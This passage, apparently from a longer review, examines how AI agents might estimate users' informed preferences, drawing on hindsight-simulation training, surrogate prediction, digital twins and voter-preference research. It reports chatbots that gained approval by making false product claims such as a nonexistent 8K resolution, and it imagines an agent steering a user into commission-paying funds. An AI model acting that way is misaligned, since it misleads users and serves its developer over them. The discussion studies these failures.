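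In a 2026 survey, 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. That share is low if such influence is a serious wrong, but the other respondents don't necessarily welcome it, and "influence" includes both reminders to take medication and sales pitches.

In *Free to Fail?* (2023), the economists Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues tested whether members of the American public would step in when someone was about to choose against their own preferences because of a mistaken belief about the options. A large majority stepped in when they could give the person the correct information, but only a minority did when they had to take the choice away. This held whether or not the person was responsible for the mistake. Dana's situation is very similar, apart from the AI, so the results suggest that most people would tell her about the mistake and let her choose.

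People are less likely to respect an informed choice when they disapprove of it. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had participants decide which sooner or later payments another person could choose from. Participants often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and they believed they were helping. They seemed to steer others towards the choices they aspired to make themselves. Someone who takes a smaller payment today may know every relevant fact, so the participants probably weren't correcting ignorance. Fulay and colleagues found something similar in language models. When the models voted as trustees, their votes moved towards their own default positions. Both results favour rules that keep the choice with the user, because even someone who sincerely wants to help can't easily tell another person's mistake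 from a difference in taste.

### What it costs to ask

The main practical objection to the inform-and-obey view is that people delegate to save attention, and an agent that told its user everything relevant and then waited for a decision would save them very little.

Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises two recent studies of this trade-off, one by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto and the other by the University of Washington. Both showed users the decisions an agent had made without being told to. Users then deferred to the agent less and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. In interviews for the DeepMind study, 10 of 12 people said they watched agents to catch errors, yet 11 drifted off to other work, and seven of those to their phones or social media. Neither study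 involved real stakes or compared this approach with asking clarifying questions first, so the size of the trade-off in practice is uncertain.

An agent can calculate when to ask the user instead of guessing. Let *p* be the chance that the agent correctly guesses what the user would want, *L* the loss if it guesses wrong, and *c* the loss from asking, including the delay. Assume for now that asking always yields the right choice. The average loss from acting without asking is then (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the agent should ask whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

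| Decision | Chance the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Average loss if it acts unasked | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy the shares | 70% | 10 | 1 | 3 | Ask |
| Which account to pay from | 98% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Act |

In both rows, asking costs a tenth as much as a mistake, although each cost is ten times higher in the first row. The agent should therefore act without asking only if its guess is more than 90% likely to be right, which is true for the account but not for the shares.

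If an agent makes 200 choices a day like the one about the account, asking about all of them loses 20 units of value, while acting on its guesses loses 4. This is a good reason to let agents fill in details, but an agent needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. If it estimates that 98% of its guesses are right and the true figure is 85%, each choice it makes without asking loses 0.15 units on average. Asking would have lost only 0.1, so the agent should have asked.

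The assumption that asking always yields the right choice is optimistic, since Dana might skim the message and tap "yes". Suppose she would choose correctly 75% of the time after being asked about the shares. Asking then has an expected loss of 3.5, with 2.5 from her mistakes and 1 from the interruption, while acting alone has an expected loss of 3. The calculation now favors making a large decision about Dana's savings without her to spare her an interruption, even though her judgment would be better than the agent's.

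Most people would reject that advice, because the calculation counts only results. One can represent the idea that the decision is Dana's by adding a penalty, *k*, for making it without her. In the table, where asking always works, any *k* above 0.08 would make the agent ask about the account. A *k* that large seems excessive for such a trivial detail, but *k* could reasonably be large for $20,000 of savings. Defenders of the two proposals could disagree about *k* even if they agreed on all the other numbers.

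The calculation also assumes that the agent can ask. If Dana is on a flight and left no instructions for the case, an inform-and-obey agent can't inform her, and simply obeying would amount to pandering. If it waits, the market will close, and the agent will have made a decision for her. In such cases the view needs either an agreement made in advance or an estimate of what she would want.

### The duties of an assistant

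The views so far all base what the assistant should do on the user's preferences or decisions, so they give it no reason to refuse when Dana wants help ruining a colleague. The duties of the assistant's role can provide one. A decent accountant won't help a client defraud someone, however well informed the client is, and doesn't need a theory of the client's preferences to know not to.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue for a standard of this kind in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think preferences leave out too much of what people value. Dana may value both loyalty and security without having any rate at which she would trade one for the other, so a single ranking of her options would misdescribe her. They also point out that the standard theory of rational choice tells an agent how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable. They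 propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms.

Roles can settle questions that preferences leave open. In the United States, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when recommending a share, but has much lighter duties when the customer comes up with the order herself. Two agents with the same information might also have different duties to Dana, depending on whether she hired an adviser or a tool for placing orders. She could find out in advance which duties applied and complain if the agent didn't meet them, whereas it would be much harder for her to inspect an agent's private estimate of what she would want if she were informed.

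Still, any account of an assistant's role has to say something about what users want. An assistant is expected to use good sense when its instructions don't cover a situation, which often means asking what the person would want if they knew about the problem. The norms that define the role may also be bad if badly informed people negotiate them. One alternative is to use the norms people *would* accept if they understood the issues, but that relies on informed preferences again, this time those of an idealized public. This is probably safer than estimating what Dana would want on a particular afternoon, because people can debate a general rule before it affects anyone. So far there has been little actual negotiation. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance its new Spec strikes, but the company still writes the document.

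Following the duties of a role also doesn't by itself prevent paternalism. In Oken's 1961 survey of American doctors, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors were following the norms of their role as they understood them. A role-based standard respects people only as much as the role's norms do, and nobody yet has long experience of what a good AI assistant should be.

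### Fiduciaries

Law offers a more settled model in the fiduciary, such as a trustee or an investment adviser, who must act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman set out how to build an AI system that meets these duties. The designer works out the system's context, identifies the people it serves and assesses their best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires.

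A duty of loyalty emphasizes conflicts of interest more than the informed-preference standard does. Suppose the company that built Dana's agent earns a commission on certain funds. The agent could steer her into one of them and sincerely report that an informed Dana would want it, and she would have trouble proving otherwise. A rule against undisclosed commissions is much easier to enforce, because an auditor can look for payments without knowing what Dana would want if she were informed.

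The duty of care depends more on preferences. American regulators expect an investment adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The client sets the aims and the adviser contributes knowledge, roughly as under the informed-preference standard. But "best interest" can also be read paternalistically, as whatever the fiduciary decides is good for the client regardless of those objectives.

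A fiduciary's freedom to act on its own judgment depends on the powers the client has granted. An adviser whose client insists on a foolish purchase can argue against it or decline to take part, but may not quietly buy something else. A manager with discretion over the whole account can choose the investments without asking. If Dana had hired her agent on those terms, it could have put her money in a diversified fund without wronging her. She gave it a specific order instead, so a fiduciary agent that ignored the order would exceed its powers even if it was right about the shares.

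### Flourishing

The most ambitious alternative aims for the user's flourishing, meaning a life that goes well as a whole, with such things as health, friendship and the development of one's abilities. This approach faces the question, raised in *Positive Alignment*, of when an AI system may resist its user.

This standard can explain cases that the others handle badly. A lonely man, for example, might talk to an AI companion every evening, know the research on loneliness, and prefer to go on as he is. He has no false belief to correct and has already made his decision, so under both the informed-preference standard and the inform-and-obey view, the companion should carry on. Someone who cares about his flourishing might think the companion should at least encourage him to call a friend.

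But someone has to decide what flourishing consists of. If the developer decides, and the companion acts on that view against the man's informed wishes, that is strong paternalism. If the man decides, the companion is again following his informed preference, this time about his life as a whole instead of one evening. That may be an improvement, because people often endorse broad aims that their daily choices neglect. The companion then has a reason to remind him of an aim he has expressed, such as seeing more of his brother, but no reason to press on him an ideal of sociability that he rejects.

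A developer can also use an idea of flourishing to shape what it builds without letting the system override anyone. For example, it can decline to train a companion to keep people talking. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. Its release notes describe a section added to the Spec in October 2025 that discourages its models from behaving in ways that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI placed the section at the root level, where no user could switch it off. An adult who understood the risks and still wanted such a companion would have had to look elsewhere.

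## How an informed self is constructed, and by whom

To say what an informed Dana would want, her agent has to decide what the informed Dana is like. It starts from the Dana it knows and has to choose which facts to add, how vividly to present them, which of her thoughts to treat as errors, and which of her traits to leave alone. Each choice can change the answer, and Dana's order doesn't settle any of them.

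### The choices inside an idealization

The filing is the obvious fact to add. The agent could also add how often firms that issue such warnings go on to default, or remind Dana that a collapse would cost her the job as well as the savings. If most such firms recover, Dana would be more frightened if she had read only the filing than if she also knew the recovery rate. Adding everything doesn't solve this problem, because someone who had absorbed all of the firm's accounts would be something like a financial analyst, and might have come to feel differently about money.

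The agent can also present the same fact in different ways. It can imagine Dana reading the words "may default", or reading an account by workers who lost their jobs and savings in the same week. Both could be accurate, but the second is more likely to put her off. The account may inform her better by showing her what the loss would be like, or it may scare her out of a risk she already understood. A colleague's equally true story of how the firm survived its last crisis might have the opposite effect.

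Some of Dana's thoughts are errors by anyone's standard, such as the idea that companies like hers never fail. Her attitude to risk is harder to classify. The economist Maurice Allais devised a set of gambles in which many people's choices break the standard theory of rational choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recall that when Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An agent that corrects Dana's attitude to risk is therefore taking a position in a dispute that careful people haven't settled.

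The hardest choice is how to treat Dana's loyalty to the firm. Suppose the agent takes the filing into account and estimates that the shares would leave her $2,000 worse off than a diversified fund, but that backing the firm is worth about $3,000 to her, judging by what she has given up for it before. If loyalty is one of her values, the informed Dana buys the shares and comes out about $1,000 ahead by her own values. But the agent might treat her loyalty as a bias, since people tend to trust what is familiar. It would then remove the $3,000 along with her other mistakes, and the informed Dana would choose the fund.

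More evidence about her behaviour may not help. Say she turned down a better-paid job at a rival last year. An agent that counts loyalty as a value will see this as a sign of how much the firm matters to her, while one that counts it as a bias will conclude that it has already cost her a pay rise.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this problem is general. They describe a person using a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The reward function specifies how valuable each action is to that person in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias, and turns the reward function into behaviour. The result is a policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer who knows π has to find a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π.

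Any goals *R* are compatible with Dana's behaviour π, because there is always some planner that turns *R* into π, even if it is only one that ignores goals and produces π regardless. This is true even for an observer who knows π perfectly, so watching Dana for longer wouldn't solve the problem.

One might reply that many of these explanations are silly and that the observer should prefer the simplest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity doesn't help, because some silly explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

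- Dana has no goals and just does what she does.
- Dana's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- Dana's only goal at each moment is to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form. A sensible account of her goals and biases is probably longer, because it also has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it.

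Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't even let us distinguish their goals from the opposite goals. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats every goal as its reverse, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. So a Dana who wants to lose money and goes about it backwards behaves exactly like a Dana who wants to make money, and describing the first takes hardly any more words than describing the second.

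People often agree about what someone else's goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. A language model presumably learns many of them from human writing, so Dana's agent is unlikely to infer that she wants to be poor. The limits of observation matter more where people's assumptions differ, as they do about whether loyalty to an employer is a good reason to risk one's savings. Asking Dana how rational she thinks she is may not settle such a case either, because people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions.

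Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using models that assume people make fairly good use of limited time and attention. Under such a model, Dana hasn't read the filing probably because she is busy, and she is unlikely to be trying to lose money. This would rule out most absurd explanations, but a busy person's loyalty could still be either a value or a bias.

A workable rule is to count a motive as a value unless the person disowns it. Dana has never disowned her loyalty, so it counts as a value. Ted, the smoker who wished he had never started, has disowned his craving, so an agent may leave it out when working out what he wants. This rule is a normative assumption too, but users can understand it and object to it, and they decide which of their motives count as values.

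Researchers are already building systems that guess at motives. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes one that can observe someone's computer use over several days. It groups observations that seem connected or in tension, and a reasoning model proposes a motive behind each group. The system then groups those explanations and repeats the process. One of the paper's examples of a deep inference is that a woman prefers a writing tool because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic.

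On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the system's inferences about them at 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier system. They rated its accuracy somewhat lower, at 1.30 against 1.72. In another test with 12 people, an agent guided by these inferences proposed actions that better addressed their underlying needs. Such ratings are useful, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms they are just more behaviour. If the system infers that someone sees herself as a serious academic, she may agree because it is true or because she likes how it sounds.

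### Hindsight simulation

Another approach is to leave the judgement to users but ask for it later, when they know more. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method.

Someone who rates advice right after a conversation is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the assistant's words shape that prediction. A model in training can therefore raise its score by making users more hopeful, even if nothing turns out better for them.

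The method compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs. Let *U*(*s*; θ) be how well things go for her in that state, given what she decides to do after the conversation and given her preferences, θ. *U* adds up her rewards over time and counts later ones for less. Then:

Foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*; θ)

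Hindsight value = Σ *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*; θ)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability that the customer gives to *s* after talking to the assistant, and *w*(*s*) is the probability given by a world model, a system that predicts what will happen. The two values differ only in which of these probabilities they use.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot tells her that the cheapest set has it, although the product details don't give a resolution, and she buys that set. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if it fails to meet the requirement. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. This customer is sure she bought the cheapest suitable set, so the foresight value is 1. If the world model gives the set only a 20% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

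The conversation still affects the hindsight value through what she buys, as it should, because good advice leads to good purchases. But it mustn't affect the predicted result of buying a given television. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the chatbot's words out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the chatbot's claim about 8K, the world model might simulate a television that had it, and training would reward the false claim. The world model can still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't earn reward by misleading it.

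The training loop has five steps:

1. A language model plays a customer with a fixed requirement, who consults the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer picks one of three products in each shop, or buys nothing.
3. The world model simulates the result, and the customer learns whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service.
5. The researchers collect 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice, and train the chatbot to give the sort of answer that customers preferred.

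For comparison, they trained other chatbots on the same kind of data without the third step. In one such run, the simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their true utility, the score for the purchase itself, fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, the same model scored 0.41 on satisfaction and 0.18 on true utility.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, a choice the researchers used to measure regret.

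| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is better evidence against relying on approval than the sycophancy studies provide, because the same people judged the chatbots both before and after they were informed.

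This is also the easy case, because the researchers gave each participant a requirement in advance and it stayed the same throughout, so θ is identical in both lines of the formulas. Nobody had to decide whether wanting 8K was a value or a bias, and the informed customer differed from the actual one by a single fact. Dana's loyalty is part of θ, so a method that takes θ as given can't determine how much weight that loyalty deserves.

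Investments also involve more luck than televisions do. If Dana's firm recovers and the shares double, she might give a high hindsight rating to an agent that hid the filing from her. Simulation has an advantage over real experience because a world model can run many futures, including those in which the firm defaults. But the average across those futures is only as good as the model's estimate of the chance of default.

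Liang and colleagues also report a failure. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines on sale had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot, trained with hindsight, said that only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. In this version of the method, customers learned about the product they chose but not about the ones they passed over, so the feedback did little to reward the chatbot for mentioning a better deal.

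### Asking real users again

Developers could also collect hindsight ratings from real users. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension called BITE that does this. BITE prompts users to rate a chatbot's answer soon after a conversation about something like travel, shopping or homework. If they later open a related email, such as a booking confirmation, it shows them the old conversation so they can say whether they would now rate the answer differently.

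Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and obtained follow-up ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours later. Participants revised their trust in the answer 40 times, lowering it 32 times and raising it 8 times. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another consulted several research papers and raised his rating for accuracy.

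The direction fits what Liang and colleagues found, but the evidence is thin. All the revisions came from eight people, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. Trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five. An email is a weak sign that someone acted on the advice. BITE didn't record how things turned out, so Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one should have known. The questions themselves may have changed people's views. One participant said the repeated questions had made her warier of the chatbot's praise.

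### How well others predict a person's choices

Sometimes nobody can ask the person in time, and someone has to predict what they would say. Medical researchers have studied such predictions for decades. When patients can't decide for themselves, most American states have doctors turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Studies of how accurate the predictions are address only the question.

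*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right in about 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and physicians did worse than either.

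It is less clear whether discussing the subject beforehand makes guesses more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent study of older couples, concludes from earlier research that planning doesn't easily improve accuracy. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that puts median agreement at 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much more accurate guesses.

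Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

High percentages can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study using hypothetical strokes, surrogates who knew the patients guessed whether they would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates and patients agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

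Some of the errors may come from the predictor's own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people couldn't fully set aside their own wishes when deciding for a partner, and suggested that their mistakes might reflect differences in attitude to risk. Other errors are probably unavoidable. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of someone's past wishes would sometimes be wrong about their current ones.

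Software might predict patients' preferences better than relatives do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose a language model trained further on information about the individual patient. They haven't finished a prototype, but a similar one that other researchers built using different methods was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as a relative.

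#### Digital twins

The same idea exists outside medicine as the digital twin, a language model that uses one person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, where 1 means a twin matches a person's answers as well as that person matches their own earlier answers. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, which are closer to Dana's decision, the interview-based twins scored 0.66.

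*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, which gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the two on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, one given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500-plus answers helped a little in telling people apart, with an average correlation between twin and person of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, but both correlations are low.

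Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer an explanation. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from the average. The twins predicted the averages fairly well but the departures poorly. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. That comparison favours the average somewhat, because computing it requires other people's answers to the same question, which the twins mostly didn't have.

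Some participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their departures persisted, so the departures weren't just noise. Most of this stable part was specific to both the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz and dislikes coriander more than most people do. The twins recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

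Better models and methods have helped only modestly so far. Ahn and colleagues found that twins built on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, both since surpassed, did no better than those built on the older GPT-4.1, and that training models further on people's answers made them worse at capturing what was specific to each person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised the share of exactly correct predictions from about 57% to 62% by selecting the past answers relevant to each new question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, also found that many models stay close to the population average, and warns that a low average error doesn't show that a twin reflects the individual.

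A twin of Dana would therefore probably respond to the filing much as a typical employee would. Her loyalty is part of what makes her untypical, and twins miss that sort of trait. But Ahn and colleagues found that twins captured much more of what was individual about people on questions about their support for policies, so an agent's accuracy on one subject may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

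Peng and colleagues also found that twins tend to be "hyper-rational" compared with the people they imitate, which makes them less accurate at predicting what someone will actually do. This trait might seem useful for estimating informed preferences, since the informed self is supposed to reason well, but a twin that reasons well and has lost most of what is particular to Dana is closer to a well-informed stranger than to an informed Dana.

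### Predictions that nobody can check

All of these predictors were built to match what people actually said, so researchers could compare the predictions with the answers. Checking a prediction of someone's informed preference requires the person to become informed. This is sometimes easy. Dana's agent can predict how she will respond to the filing, show her the filing, and see whether the prediction was right.

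Researchers could do the same on a larger scale by withholding a relevant fact from volunteers, having an assistant predict what each would choose after learning it, and then revealing it. This would test the skill an assistant needs when its user is missing a fact. The twin studies didn't test this, since their participants answered with whatever they already knew.

It would work less well for errors of reasoning. An agent can't hand Dana better reasoning the way it can hand her a document. If she changes her mind after hearing an argument, the argument may have corrected a mistake or just been persuasive.

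Earp and colleagues point out that sometimes a prediction can't be checked directly. An incapacitated patient can't confirm it, and may die without ever being able to. Patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before, because the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on people who can still decide, using imagined scenarios, and comparing the results with relatives' guesses. This can show which is more accurate, but not how often it is right about incapacitated patients. Similarly, political scientists can't inform a whole electorate, so they estimate its informed preferences statistically.

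### The developer's interest, and who can check

Whoever produces an estimate that nobody can check has a lot of freedom. The company that builds Dana's agent decides, directly or through training, which facts the informed Dana learns and which of her motives count as errors. A company that earns commission on funds gains by treating employees' loyalty as a bias, while one that runs share-purchase plans for employers gains by treating it as a value. Neither has to lie or make the choice deliberately, because keeping whichever version of its agent brings in more money may be enough to determine how the agent treats loyalty.

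Users can resist through their own behaviour, but it may be hard work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user facing a system that recommends whatever holds her attention longest. Her reflective side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides for how long. Suppose she wants calm music while she works and plays it for 10 minutes at a time, but songs by her favourite singer keep her listening for 30. To make calm music the better choice for the system, she has to refuse the singer's songs more than two-thirds of the time, giving up some enjoyment each time.

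This is worthwhile for a user only if she looks far enough ahead. In the model, users who are too short-sighted end up serving the system's goal. Shirali finds that a signal requiring a little extra effort, such as another click to show real disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead users have to look. The result is mathematical and involves no real users, but it suggests that a low-effort way to object could do a lot of good.

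Outsiders can run some checks without knowing what an informed Dana would want. They can give an agent the same invented user twice, change only which option pays the developer, and see whether the estimate changes. They can also ask developers to publish their normative assumptions, such as a list of the motives their agents treat as errors. And they can compare an agent's predictions with a crude baseline, as Ahn and colleagues could do with the twins because other teams, including Peng and colleagues, had released their data. The interviews behind the most encouraging result for twins aren't public, so outsiders can't examine that result as closely.

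Users can also check an estimate before anyone relies on it. Earp and colleagues cite Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's treatment instructions while the patient can still approve or edit them. Dana's agent could show her in advance its guesses that she would want to hear about any default warning and that backing the firm matters to her up to a certain sum. She could cross out any wrong guesses and later compare the agent's reasons for a trade with the list she had approved. But she would approve that list before she knew about the loan, so the agent could learn from it how much she generally cares about the firm, but not how she would take this news.

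## Enlightened preferences of voters: how they are estimated

In political science, an enlightened preference is the view a citizen would hold if they were as well informed as the best-informed citizens. Researchers have estimated such preferences from surveys since the 1990s, and a few writers have even proposed governing by the estimates. The research estimates how much people's wants change when they know more, a question Dana's agent also faces.

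Some theorists equate people's interests with their enlightened preferences. Jane Mansbridge, whom Scott Althaus quotes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, describes interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". This includes what people would learn by living with each option before choosing. Nobody has perfect information, so survey researchers use a lower standard. They look at how well-informed people vote and estimate how everyone else would vote if they knew as much.

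### Why ignorance might not matter

Most voters know little about politics, but one common argument is that this does no harm because they use shortcuts, such as endorsements and party labels. During the 1976 campaign, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that this gave Mexican-American voters good reason to be suspicious of him, since familiarity with a group's culture is an easy test of whether a politician understands its problems. Larry Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate* (2008), replies that nobody knows whether the test was reliable. Ford may have cared about those voters as much as his rival for the nomination, Ronald Reagan, did.

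The other argument is that mistakes cancel out. The French theorist Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a large group can judge much better than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But this works only if their mistakes are independent. If the same misleading advert fools thousands of people, their votes all move in the same direction, and adding more voters doesn't help.

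### How the estimate works

Bartels tested both arguments in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter proposed a similar method independently in the same year. It has four steps:

1. Place each respondent on a scale of political knowledge from 0 to 1. Most researchers use a quiz, with questions such as which party controls the Senate. Bartels used the interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed.
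2. Estimate how votes depend on social traits such as age, income, religion and region, and let the effect of each trait vary with knowledge. High income might push well-informed people towards one party and hardly affect the others.
3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their social traits alone, and recompute how likely each person is to vote for each candidate.
4. Average these probabilities to get a simulated election result, and compare it with the real one.

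In symbols, the model in the second step is:

P(person *i* votes Republican) = Φ( Σₖ [*a*ₖ*K*ᵢ + *b*ₖ(1 − *K*ᵢ)] × *X*ᵢₖ )

Here *K*ᵢ is the person's knowledge and *X*ᵢₖ is their value for trait *k*. One "trait" equals 1 for everybody, which gives the model a starting level. The weight *a*ₖ is the effect of trait *k* on a fully informed person, and *b*ₖ is its effect on a completely uninformed one. Someone halfway up the knowledge scale gets a weight halfway between the two. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Setting *K*ᵢ to 1 removes the *b* terms, so the person's enlightened preference is Φ(Σₖ *a*ₖ*X*ᵢₖ).

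This example uses invented numbers, and straight lines in place of Φ. Suppose support for the sitting president falls from 60% among the least informed renters to 40% among the best informed, and rises from 50% to 60% among homeowners over the same range. Half the voters are renters, with an average knowledge of 0.4, and half are homeowners, with an average of 0.6.

| Invented example | Support now | Support if fully informed | Change |
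|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 52% | 40% | −12 |
| Homeowners | 56% | 60% | +4 |
| All voters | 54% | 50% | −4 |

This president has four points more support than he would have if voters were informed. Being informed would change the average voter's probability of supporting him by eight points, but renters and homeowners would shift in opposite directions, so their shifts partly cancel in the total.

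### How far votes and opinions move

In the real elections, Bartels found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. So shortcuts seem to help voters, but they don't come close to replacing knowledge.

Many, but not all, of these deviations cancelled out in the totals. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. On average, the popular vote differed from the simulated result by three points, which Bartels notes is more than enough to swing a close election. The evidence of a gap was strong for the four elections from 1980 to 1992.

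The 10-point figure is a net change, and the method can't estimate the share of voters who would switch. In the invented example, renters' support falls by 12 points, so at least 12% of renters must change their minds, but the true number could be much higher if others switch the opposite way. Gábor Tóka, who has used the method widely, calls estimating the number of switchers "a task impossible" in *Can Voters Be Equal?* (2003). A model would have to include all of the countless attitudes that affect how a person would respond to information. He thinks the method works for the vote shares of whole groups, because estimating those doesn't require knowing who within the group would switch.

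Tóka also warns against treating the simulated results as what would have happened. "Full" information is an arbitrary level set by the researcher's choice of scale. And if voters had really known more, the parties would have campaigned differently and perhaps offered different policies.

Policy opinions show similar effects. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied this kind of simulation to more than 40 policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. It found that polls can significantly misrepresent what an equally well-informed public would think, partly because average knowledge is modest and partly because some groups know more than others. The public may look more progressive on some issues than it would if everyone were well informed, and more conservative on others. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, the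 economist Bryan Caplan, who admires this research, summarizes it as showing that informed opinion is generally more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones.

Other methods give smaller estimates of the effects. When researchers simulate turnout as well as vote choice, more knowledge mainly makes Americans more likely to vote and more committed to the choice they already leaned towards. The few who change sides largely cancel each other out. Jasjeet Sekhon's *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* uses matching to compare poorly informed people with well-informed people who resemble them in other respects. The two groups voted much alike in established democracies but not in new ones.

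Tóka's *Citizen Information, Election Outcomes and Good Governance* (2008) casts some doubt on that contrast. He applied versions of Bartels's method to 70 elections in 37 countries and found no significant difference between old and new democracies in the gap between actual and simulated results. The gap was larger where votes were spread over more parties. It seems that information changes some votes, but that nobody knows very precisely how many.

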